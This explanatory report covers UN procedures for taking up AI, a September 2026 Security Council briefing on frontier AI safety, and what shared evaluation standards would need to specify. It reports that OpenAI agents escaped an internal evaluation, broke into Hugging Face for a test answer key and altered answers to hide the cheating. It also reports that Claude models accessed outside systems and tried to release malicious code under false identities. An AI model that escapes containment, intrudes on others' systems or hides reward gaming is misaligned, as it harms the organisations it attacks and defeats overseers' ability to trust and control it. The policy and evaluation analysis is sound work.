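# Proposals for a UN forum on AI safety: shared evaluation standards, cooperation and the objections of states

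## What the Security Council and other UN bodies can do about AI

The United Nations deals with artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the Security Council, whose 15 members have primary responsibility for international peace and security, and the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. For years most UN discussion of AI and security was about autonomous weapons and took place in specialist groups. More recently, scientists, company heads and some governments have pressed for an agreement among states on how to test the most capable AI systems and how to report what goes wrong with them. The Council heard that request on 23 September 2026, at a session that France convened. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the session as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman,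 the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, asked there for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model at the frontier today will probably not be there in two years. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it stops work when someone tells it to.

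What any UN body could do with a proposal for shared evaluations depends on voting rules that are much older than the technology.

### Votes and vetoes

The Security Council has 15 members, each with one vote. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, procedural decisions need nine votes in favour from any members. Decisions on all other matters, which diplomats call substantive, also need nine votes, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member can therefore veto a substantive proposal by voting no, even if the other 14 members support it.

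A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. The Council has never required all five permanent members to vote in favour, although the word "concurring", read literally, would seem to demand it. In an extreme case, resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with only one permanent member voting for it and the other four abstaining. According to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, that had last happened in 1973.

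In the Council's early years, members fought over which matters were procedural. They voted first on this "preliminary question", and a permanent member could sometimes veto both the answer and the proposal itself. Practice has since settled many of the disputed cases. Procedural matters include adding an agenda item, convening or suspending a meeting, and inviting an outsider to speak, according to *Procedural Vote* (2024), a guide by the independent group Security Council Report. No permanent member can veto any of these. The ten elected members could in principle outvote all five permanent members on whether to hold a meeting, but any seven members can prevent one by voting no or abstaining.

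Most Security Council meetings never come to a vote, and the presidency matters in these meetings. It rotates monthly among the members in the English alphabetical order of their names. The president chairs the Council, proposes the month's programme and usually chooses the subject of a prominent meeting. For that meeting it circulates a concept note, a short paper that explains the theme and lists questions for the speakers. South Korea, president in September 2025, sent its note on AI to the Secretary-General six days before the debate. According to the UN transcript of that debate, the president proposed to invite the speakers, heard no objection and declared the matter decided.

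If a member objects and talks fail, the Council votes. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted 32 such votes at formal meetings up to August 2025, eight of them in 2024. Of the 12 proposals that Security Council Report lists between 2014 and February 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine votes, the minimum required. Members who expected opposition sometimes settled the result in advance by gathering nine signatures on a letter to the president.

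A Council president with eight reliable allies can therefore hold a meeting on AI, and choose who speaks at it, even if the United States, China or Russia objects. Any of those three countries can still veto a resolution.

### What a meeting can produce

A resolution is the Council's most formal decision. It is a numbered text that members adopt by vote, normally under the substantive rule, and in some cases it binds every UN member state. A presidential statement is weaker. The president issues it in the Council's name, without a vote, once all 15 members have agreed on the wording, so any member, permanent or elected, can hold it up.

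Wording about technology has been difficult to agree on even at this lower level. In September 2026 the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries a UN News story from 11 September, describes reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and over new language on technology. The Council has had counter-terrorism machinery since 2001, so a first text on the safety of frontier AI would presumably be harder to agree on.

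The Security Council can hold several kinds of meetings, none of which has to produce an agreed text. At a briefing, invited speakers such as UN officials or scientists address the Council and its members respond. At an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak, so the meeting can run very long. South Korea's debate on AI went into a second day, and the recording of the resumed session, United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lasts more than three hours.

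An Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, is an informal meeting that one or more Security Council members organise in their own name. It cannot adopt anything on the Council's behalf. Greece, France and South Korea held one on AI on 4 April 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published beforehand, the meeting would be held in a conference room, broadcast publicly and open to all UN member states and accredited civil society organisations. The briefers were a Greek official, a researcher from the UN's disarmament institute and a UN adviser on information integrity. States often use this format first for a new subject because it needs nobody's permission.

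### The Council's meetings on AI before September 2026

The United Kingdom called the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, a high-level briefing on 18 July 2023 about the technology's opportunities and risks for peace and security. Speakers discussed its uses in peacekeeping, the dangers to global security and the need for international governance, according to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* summary. The United States called the second meeting, on 19 December 2024. Speakers raised risks including AI-enabled cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and widening inequality between countries, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) summary. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Council that every moment of delay in setting up international guardrails increased the danger, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security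 Council* (2024).

Neither meeting seems to have led to a decision. In August 2025, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the Council's documents on the subject as the records of these two meetings and a single agreed text, a presidential statement of 21 October 2024. Switzerland drafted the statement, which dealt with science and technology in general and committed the Council to considering scientific advances more systematically.

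South Korea's open debate on 24 September 2025 was the third formal meeting and by far the largest. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the concept note, in which his government asked which risks of misuse were most immediate, how the Council could address them with its existing tools, and how it could help ensure that states apply AI in line with international law. The briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University.

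Bengio, whose remarks came closest to the concerns of the following year, told members that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. Choi was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build all the leading models, and she asked for smaller systems that need less data. States were divided on other questions. In the meeting summary, United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, Poland's president wants the Council to lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, Panama's foreign minister asks for an international regulatory framework, several African leaders warn of digital colonialism, and the United States rejects centralised international control. The summary records no vote or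 agreed text.

On 31 December 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. A statement by four members is not an act of the Council. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, observed that the statement takes no position on how to govern AI, and attributed its careful wording to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

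The last event before the French session, on 2 September 2026, was an informal interactive dialogue, an off-the-record format that yields no decision. It covered how AI could help to prevent and resolve conflicts. *Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, treats such uses as a less contested starting point for the Council than regulating military AI, which the permanent members developing it will resist.

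The Council had held three formal meetings on AI in three years and adopted no resolution on it. Disagreement over which UN body should handle AI explains much of this record. Some members think the Council has to follow the technology closely enough to anticipate threats because it is charged with keeping the peace. Others prefer the General Assembly and the specialist groups. Security Council Report notes that Russia in particular has objected that the Council might pre-empt the results of UN talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The group's longer study, *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), calls the Council's engagement with new technologies "limited, fragmented, and politically contested" and blames mainly divisions among the permanent members.

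The Council also has no standing body on AI. The Center on International Cooperation argues that creating one, or even a dedicated agenda item, would take more consensus among the permanent members than exists. This is probably right in practice, because a committee on frontier AI would have very little to examine if the United States or China refused to work with it. The formal obstacle is smaller. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the Council treat the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, which would exempt it from the veto, and the Council already treats agenda items that way.

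Members have managed to set up only an informal group. In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. A group with that remit first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News story from later that month.

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the debates matter even without decisions, because states that repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in Assembly resolutions and in UN reports build up the shared practice and sense of legal obligation from which customary international law grows. This is possible but slow, and autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that he wanted a legally binding instrument on these weapons by 2026. Around 100 countries tried to open negotiations on one in Geneva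 in November 2026, but Global Issues reported that they fell short.

### The General Assembly's track

In the General Assembly every state has one vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations. It has still done more on AI than the Security Council has.

The process began in 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. On 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create two institutions, and the General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

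The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the resolution requires them to be regionally balanced. Bengio is now its co-chair. Governments discuss how to respond to that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents an annual report to the Dialogue. Neither body can make rules, inspect companies or order tests.

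The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the Panel presented its first report there. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the event drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The turnout is good evidence that governments want a seat in these discussions, but weaker evidence that companies do. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, complained to Stokel-Walker that technology firms call for international action on safety but do not take part meaningfully when the UN discusses it. That may be a little harsh, since people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had joined an AI commission that the UN's telecommunication agency launched around the Geneva meetings. However, the commission's first call for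 action was about trust, access and practical uses of AI.

The General Assembly discusses military AI separately from civilian AI. In a resolution of 24 December 2024, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, it affirmed that international law applies in full to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report. It then agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject during 2026, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Frontier models are hard to classify as military or civilian, because a model that can repair a hospital's software may be able to use the same skill to attack it.

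Governments' interest in AI has grown very fast. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN's institutions will change more slowly. Oweke expects the Panel and the Dialogue to be reviewed only in 2027 or 2028, and he sees that review as the only time states could give them more power to develop norms. In the meantime, any member state can put a resolution on AI before the Assembly, as first the United States and then China did. A resolution endorsing a shared way to test frontier models would need a majority in the Assembly but not the consent of the Security Council's permanent members. It would not bind governments or companies.

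## How the September 2026 session was called and run

France called the session after a summer in which AI agents broke into computer systems that did not belong to the companies testing them. Diplomats and researchers call such events AI incidents. States have not agreed on a definition, but the term generally covers any event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

### The incidents of summer 2026

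The first incident that France cited ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, a group of its agents got out onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a Franco-American company with a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were after the answer key to the exercise OpenAI had set them, according to *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over the five days, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. This count is a poor measure of harm, since even listing the files in a folder counts as an action.

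The basic facts seem reliable. The count comes from the victim, which had no reason to protect OpenAI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Scientific Panel published its own description of the attack just as the General Assembly opened. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, gave the Council the same account in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said the agents had escaped in order to cheat, launched coordinated cyberattacks, and altered their answers to hide the cheating. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language.

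Anthropic reported four cases of its own, in which versions of its model Claude reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot describes Claude models entering one company's infrastructure without permission and trying to release malicious code under false identities, although they were supposed to have no internet access. He adds that both developers had already promised to secure their models better.

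The July intrusion and Anthropic's cases happened during testing, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have addressed them, and neither would a rule that only required more tests. A common standard for evaluations therefore has to cover how testers contain a model as well as what they measure.

On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed another case at a press conference in New York, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no seat on the Council, and the news did not come through any UN channel. The case fit a warning Barrot later put in writing, that governments would be naive to think they knew of every incident. France had listed only the incidents it had been told about.

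### Why France took the matter to the Security Council

The police, the courts or a national regulator would normally handle an intrusion by one company's software into another company's computers. France therefore had to justify treating it as a question of international peace and security, and gave two reasons for doing so.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as how to grow a virus or find a flaw in a network. The argument relates AI to work the Security Council already does. In 2004, for example, its resolution 1540 obliged all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

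The other is about what AI does without being told to. In his essay, Barrot argues from the summer's incidents that models can act outside the limits their designers set and are therefore a real threat. He writes that France judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. Researchers call the extreme form of this problem loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

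The incidents support the second argument better than the first, since nobody was using the agents as a weapon, but they support it only partly. The agents broke into a company to cheat on a test, which is not in itself a threat to peace between states. A similar break-in could conceivably become one, because a government that finds an AI agent from abroad in its network could mistake it for an attack by the country it came from, and the Australian disclosure shows that agents can reach government systems. Still, France was asking the Council to act on what more capable agents might do later, and the Council has usually found it easier to respond to things that have already happened.

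In late August, before a meeting had been arranged, Barrot called for an "AI discipline" based on evaluating models before deployment, monitoring them afterwards, and sharing information between states, according to an AFP report in Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). He argued that AI should also be subject to accountability, and denied that he wanted to restrain innovation or delay its spread through the economy. A month later, the briefers requested all three measures.

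France also had a diplomatic motive that had little to do with AI. It held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies that year, and a French diplomatic source told reporters that it would use both positions to defend multilateralism while international institutions were under growing pressure. Bringing the best-known people in the technology industry before the Council served that purpose regardless of what the meeting achieved.

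### Announcement and invitations

The same French source cautiously announced the meeting on Monday 14 September, nine days before it took place, saying there "should" be a Council meeting on AI and security during the General Assembly's opening weeks. The source said that France wanted to discuss the existential threat that AI could pose to humanity, and that several heads of AI companies had voiced the same worry. That day, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. But the United States could not veto the meeting, and it sent a senior official.

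France announced the speakers over the following week, starting with Altman. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), a French official gave the full list of briefers in speaking order on 22 September: Bengio, Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Hugging Face co-founder and chief executive Clément Delangue. Amodei and Delangue would speak by video link.

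The choice of companies follows from the incidents. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped, and Barrot writes that he decided to call in the heads of both companies, Altman and Amodei, because of what the models had done. Delangue ran the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The Council was also going to hear from a scientist with no product to sell. Barrot's verb, *convoquer*, can mean to summon, but a Council president can only invite, so neither Altman nor Amodei had to come.

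No Chinese company appeared, although The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) reported on 22 September, citing an unnamed source, that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been invited to make statements. Despite the headline, the source added that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend and that plans could still change. The French official's list, published the same day, had four names, none from China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*, gave the same four, citing Bloomberg. After the meeting, 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency, also named only these four as invited speakers.

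France therefore seems to have invited the two companies, but neither briefed the Council. France and the companies do not appear to have said publicly why. The companies may have declined. Chinese state media were dismissing calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic to preserve American dominance, and the heads of China's leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI systems that might deceive people or escape control. It would have been awkward for Liang to sit beside Altman and Amodei, whether he agreed with them or contradicted them.

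The absence of Chinese developers weakened the session's main proposal, because a common standard for testing frontier models is much less useful if it covers only American ones. China's ambassador spoke for the state, but the Council did not hear from the developers whether they could accept outside tests, or on what terms.

### The meeting

The Council met on the afternoon of Wednesday 23 September under the title "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". France had chosen a ministerial briefing, chaired by Barrot, rather than an open debate like the one South Korea had held a year earlier. The briefing format kept the list of speakers short in a week when nearly every state had sent ministers to New York. António Guterres, who had briefed the 2025 debate, did not speak, although he had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats facing the world.

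Bengio spoke first, as planned, according to The Next Web's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). Altman, the only company head in the room, sat at the Council's table. Amodei and Delangue joined by video, and Delangue's connection was poor, according to the Associated Press story *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026).

Barrot, who chaired the session, also spoke for France. He compared the state of AI with the start of the atomic age and with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He argued that the international community had to regulate AI now, as it had once regulated the atom, and told members that the pace at which companies develop AI's capabilities must match people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. According to 尚 and 谭, he urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen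 safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

That last request went further than most of what the company heads asked for, and the United States had come intending to refuse it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies' warnings were right. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against exclusive technology blocs, and Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

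### What the four briefers asked for

Xinhua summarised all four briefings, and Bengio published the text of his. The requests overlap a good deal but differ in how much they would require of companies and who would judge the results.

| Briefer | Testing and proof of safety | Incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy; compulsory liability insurance | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism; companies to report all security incidents | International agreements to back AI that is safe by design |
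| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Accurate and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
| Amodei | Common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control; means for states to evaluate models and verify commitments | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
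| Delangue | No specific request reported | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure; mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Wider use of open-source AI |

Incident reporting was the only request that all four briefers shared, but they meant different things by it. Bengio wants companies to report all security incidents. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, which is a much smaller set, and someone would have to decide what belongs in it. It is debatable whether the July break-in would qualify, since the agents were only after test answers. An Australian official would probably say that the health database incident did. Bengio listed a shared definition among his first steps. Until states agree on one, two governments could both report faithfully and still produce lists that nobody can compare.

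Altman and Delangue differ on who should see the reports. Altman asked for secure channels linking governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and technical experts. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. An investigator would learn far more from a trace than from the victim's own logs, because a trace also shows the agent's instructions and what it did outside the victim's machines. But a full trace of a successful attack is close to a set of directions for repeating it, and it may contain passwords or personal data. Delangue's proposal would be safer if traces were shared through secure channels like those Altman asked for, at least until the victim has repaired the flaw.

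Delangue saw secrecy as part of the danger. He told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", by which he meant that attackers may have stronger systems than defenders, and a handful of companies or countries may have stronger ones than everybody else. He thought open-source tools, which anyone can run and modify, would spread both capability and control. His company depends on open models, so he was also arguing for its interests, but as the victim of the July attack he had more reason than most to worry about defenders. Of the four, only he warned against fear-based accounts of AI. He objected in particular to science-fiction imagery and to language that treats AI systems as people. Barrot's reference to HAL 9000 was presumably one example.

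Bengio made the most demanding proposal on testing. Developers would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. The first requirement is unusual because it applies before the model exists. It would also be hard to apply, because the experts could not test the model itself and would have to judge the developer's plans, its safeguards and the results from earlier models. However, it would address the problem exposed over the summer, because a company justifying its training and testing arrangements in advance would have to show how it meant to contain its agents.

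Bengio compared the licences he wants with those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The text of his speech makes clear that these are models for how to treat frontier AI in general, although The Next Web reported a call to license AI used in those fields. National regulators issue most of the licences in all three, often under internationally agreed rules, so his request does not by itself require a world licensing authority. Bengio did not specify who would issue the licences. He also wants liability insurance to be compulsory, as in those industries, to give companies a financial reason to be careful. Insurers would need to estimate how often AI systems cause damage and how much, so the insurance would work much better once the incident reporting was working. At present, insurers would have little information beyond what companies choose to disclose.

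Altman supported part of this. He told members that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. In the published accounts, he does not say who would judge that evidence, whereas Bengio says independent experts should. This is probably the most important difference between the two, because a company that assesses its own evidence can always find it strong enough. Altman did ask for common measurement standards, which would make the evidence easier for others to understand but would not give anyone the power to reject it.

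Amodei's requests went further towards outside checks. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called AI the top issue in global security and proposed work in three areas. The first was agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification, meaning ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to check that other states are keeping their commitments. The third was common global standards for testing, together with the notification of serious incidents. On paper, the prohibition would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. But the convention has never had an inspection system, so a ban backed by tests of whether models will help with such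 weapons would be new.

The briefers also disagreed in public about whether the companies are free to slow down. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that competition traps them: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman, who spoke next, largely conceded the point, saying that he did not believe OpenAI was locked in a race it could not leave, and that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised to slow down as much as safety required. However, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) observed that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Each had promised to hold back only if it saw a threat, so the releases do not prove bad faith. But outsiders could not tell whether the companies had looked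 for threats properly, and such a promise is difficult to rely on without the verification that Amodei was asking for.

Altman and Amodei both insisted that their companies should not settle these questions alone. Altman told members that the biggest decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He pointed out that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. None of the four is reported to have presented a draft text, a deadline or a budget to the Council.

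### What came of it

Public accounts of the meeting mention no vote, resolution or presidential statement, and the meeting almost certainly produced none. The United States took part and refused new structures, so France had no chance of getting a resolution or presidential statement that created one.

On 22 September, the day before the session, 20 countries including Canada issued a joint statement calling for stronger oversight of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The statement came out on the margins of the General Assembly and was not a Council text, though it is easy to mistake for a result of the session. Canada did not have a seat on the Council.

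In an essay on 30 October, Barrot wrote that the session "marks the first step" in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is irreversible. He was judging a meeting that he had called and chaired. His claim that the effort is irreversible is hard to justify, because the session created no obligation, no working group and no date for a second meeting. France's presidency ended a week later, and its successors were free to drop the subject. Calling the session a first step is easier to defend, because the heads of two leading developers told the Council on the record that their technology could endanger humanity and that they wanted common tests and shared incident reports. Governments can quote those statements back to them when a concrete proposal arrives.

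Some activity did follow elsewhere. Miliband promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards there. The Council's informal expert group on technology also began to meet, but it had been proposed before the incidents that France cited. The clearest progress on incident reporting came outside the Council in the same week, when direct negotiations between the United States and China produced what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

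## What a shared evaluation standard would specify

Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council for common standards for testing frontier AI, but in Xinhua's summary of the briefings, neither describes what a standard would contain. An evaluation standard is an agreement on what to test, how to test it, how much effort to put in, and how to score and report the results. Without one, two competent and honest testers can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

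Governments have already drafted part of a standard. Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union work together in a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not China or Russia. The network's main text so far is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for testers that it finished in July.

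To see what a standard has to settle, suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack the computer systems that run an electricity grid.

### The harm and the tasks

The tester first has to define the harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague, because a model might be good at finding flaws in office software and useless against the equipment in a substation. NAAIMES asks testers to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, to state what they have left out, and to measure different skills separately. For the grid, the definition has to include the attacker. If the worry is an AI agent that carries out the attack alone, the tester can give the agent a target and watch. If the worry is a novice advised by a chatbot, the tester needs a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only a tool such as internet search.

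*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of discussions among the network's members, reports that they have not agreed on whether every evaluation should start from a risk model. A risk model is a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Many benchmarks are useful without one, but a test meant to protect a grid needs one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a high score should worry the grid's operator.

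Nobody can run the test on a real grid, so testers build substitutes. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides a string of text in a computer system and the model has to exploit a flaw to find it. A more realistic substitute is a cyber range, a simulated network that an attacker has to work through step by step. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study, used a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the type of equipment that runs power stations. The industrial range is closer to the grid, though a simulation may leave out the staff and alarms that would hinder a real attacker.

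A standard that named particular tasks would soon be out of date. UK AISI found that two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests, the longest of which is rated at 12 hours. Once models solve every task in a test, it can no longer measure how much more they can do.

Tasks also become less useful when developers train models on them, deliberately or not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot check whether secret tasks are well designed. A standard could reduce this problem by having testers publish how they make their tasks and release the ones they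 no longer use.

### The model and the effort

The standard has to require testers to report the exact model version, the provider and the settings, because a model's name alone does not identify what they tested. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed it to save memory.

The standard also has to specify whether the model is tested with its safeguards on. If the safeguards make the model refuse any request that seems to involve a grid, it will score zero. That score fairly describes how the product responds to an ordinary customer, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. To find that out, the tester may need a version without them, which for most frontier models only the developer can supply. A testing institute can insist on one only if it has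 the power to do so.

Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work (prompts, tools, repeated attempts, extra training) of bringing out a model's full ability. The clearest evidence that elicitation matters concerns tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A cap on tokens works like a time limit in an exam. One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it until UK AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. In a UK AISI study covered in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have wrongly reported that the models could not do these tasks.

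The right level for the cap is not obvious. In the study with the industrial control system, success kept rising as the researchers allowed more computing power, and they saw no plateau. A sensible standard would probably set the cap according to how much computing power the attacker in the definition of harm could afford. Testers would also report results at several levels of computing power, so that readers could see whether success was still rising at the highest level tested.

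Too much tuning can also make a score misleading. A tester who adjusts prompts until a model does well on a set of tasks, and then reports the score on those same tasks, will probably overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With a set of 40 tasks, this leaves 8 to 12 for the final result, which is very few for a decision about a power grid. A standard for serious harms would need far more tasks or a different split.

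### The number of attempts

Language models do not respond the same way every time, so a single attempt proves little. If a model succeeds at the grid task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises quickly with *n*.

| Attempts in each test | Tests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Now suppose that states have agreed on a threshold of 20%, so that a stated safeguard or duty applies once a model succeeds in that share of tests. A tester who allows one attempt per test reports 5% and clears the model, while another who allows ten attempts reports 40% for the same model and does not clear it. Both testers have reported honestly and correctly, because their results differ only in the number of attempts allowed.

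Researchers call the at-least-once measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. NAAIMES asks testers to choose a measure that suits their purpose and report which one they used. For an attack on the grid, pass@k is appropriate if failed attempts go unnoticed, because the attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. If the first failure sets off an alarm and the operators disconnect the system, the single-attempt rate better reflects the danger.

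The figures in the table assume that every attempt has the same 5% chance of success. A model that always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the other 19 also averages 5%, but its score would stay at 5% with fifty attempts at each task. The average alone does not distinguish these two cases, so a standard should require results for each task.

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model fails in all of 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. If it fails in all of 300 trials, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The difference matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. Ten attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time if the true rate were 14%, compared with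 about 10% of the time if it were 1%.

Running many trials is expensive, however. At 30 million tokens each, 300 trials would use 9 billion tokens. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between many short trials, which may all fail because the model runs out of tokens, and a few long ones, which leave a wide margin of error. For long tasks like an attack on a grid, a standard would probably have to accept the wide margin and require testers to report it. Even if the model fails all 300 trials, the result is evidence only about the tasks and level of effort that the tester chose.

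### Scoring, thresholds and the report

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score, because the model either submits the hidden text or does not. On a cyber range, the tester has to decide whether a model that completes five steps out of seven has failed or scored 71%. Full completion is the natural measure for an agent working alone, but a skilled attacker might need help with only some of the steps, so five out of seven could be enough.

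When a model's output is too open-ended for a simple check, testers often have another language model grade it against a list of criteria. NAAIMES asks testers to compare a sample of these grades with human judgments and to look for cheating by the model being tested, such as searching for the answers online or disabling the checks that detect a failure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answer key to a test, and a scorer who looked only at their final answers could have recorded a success.

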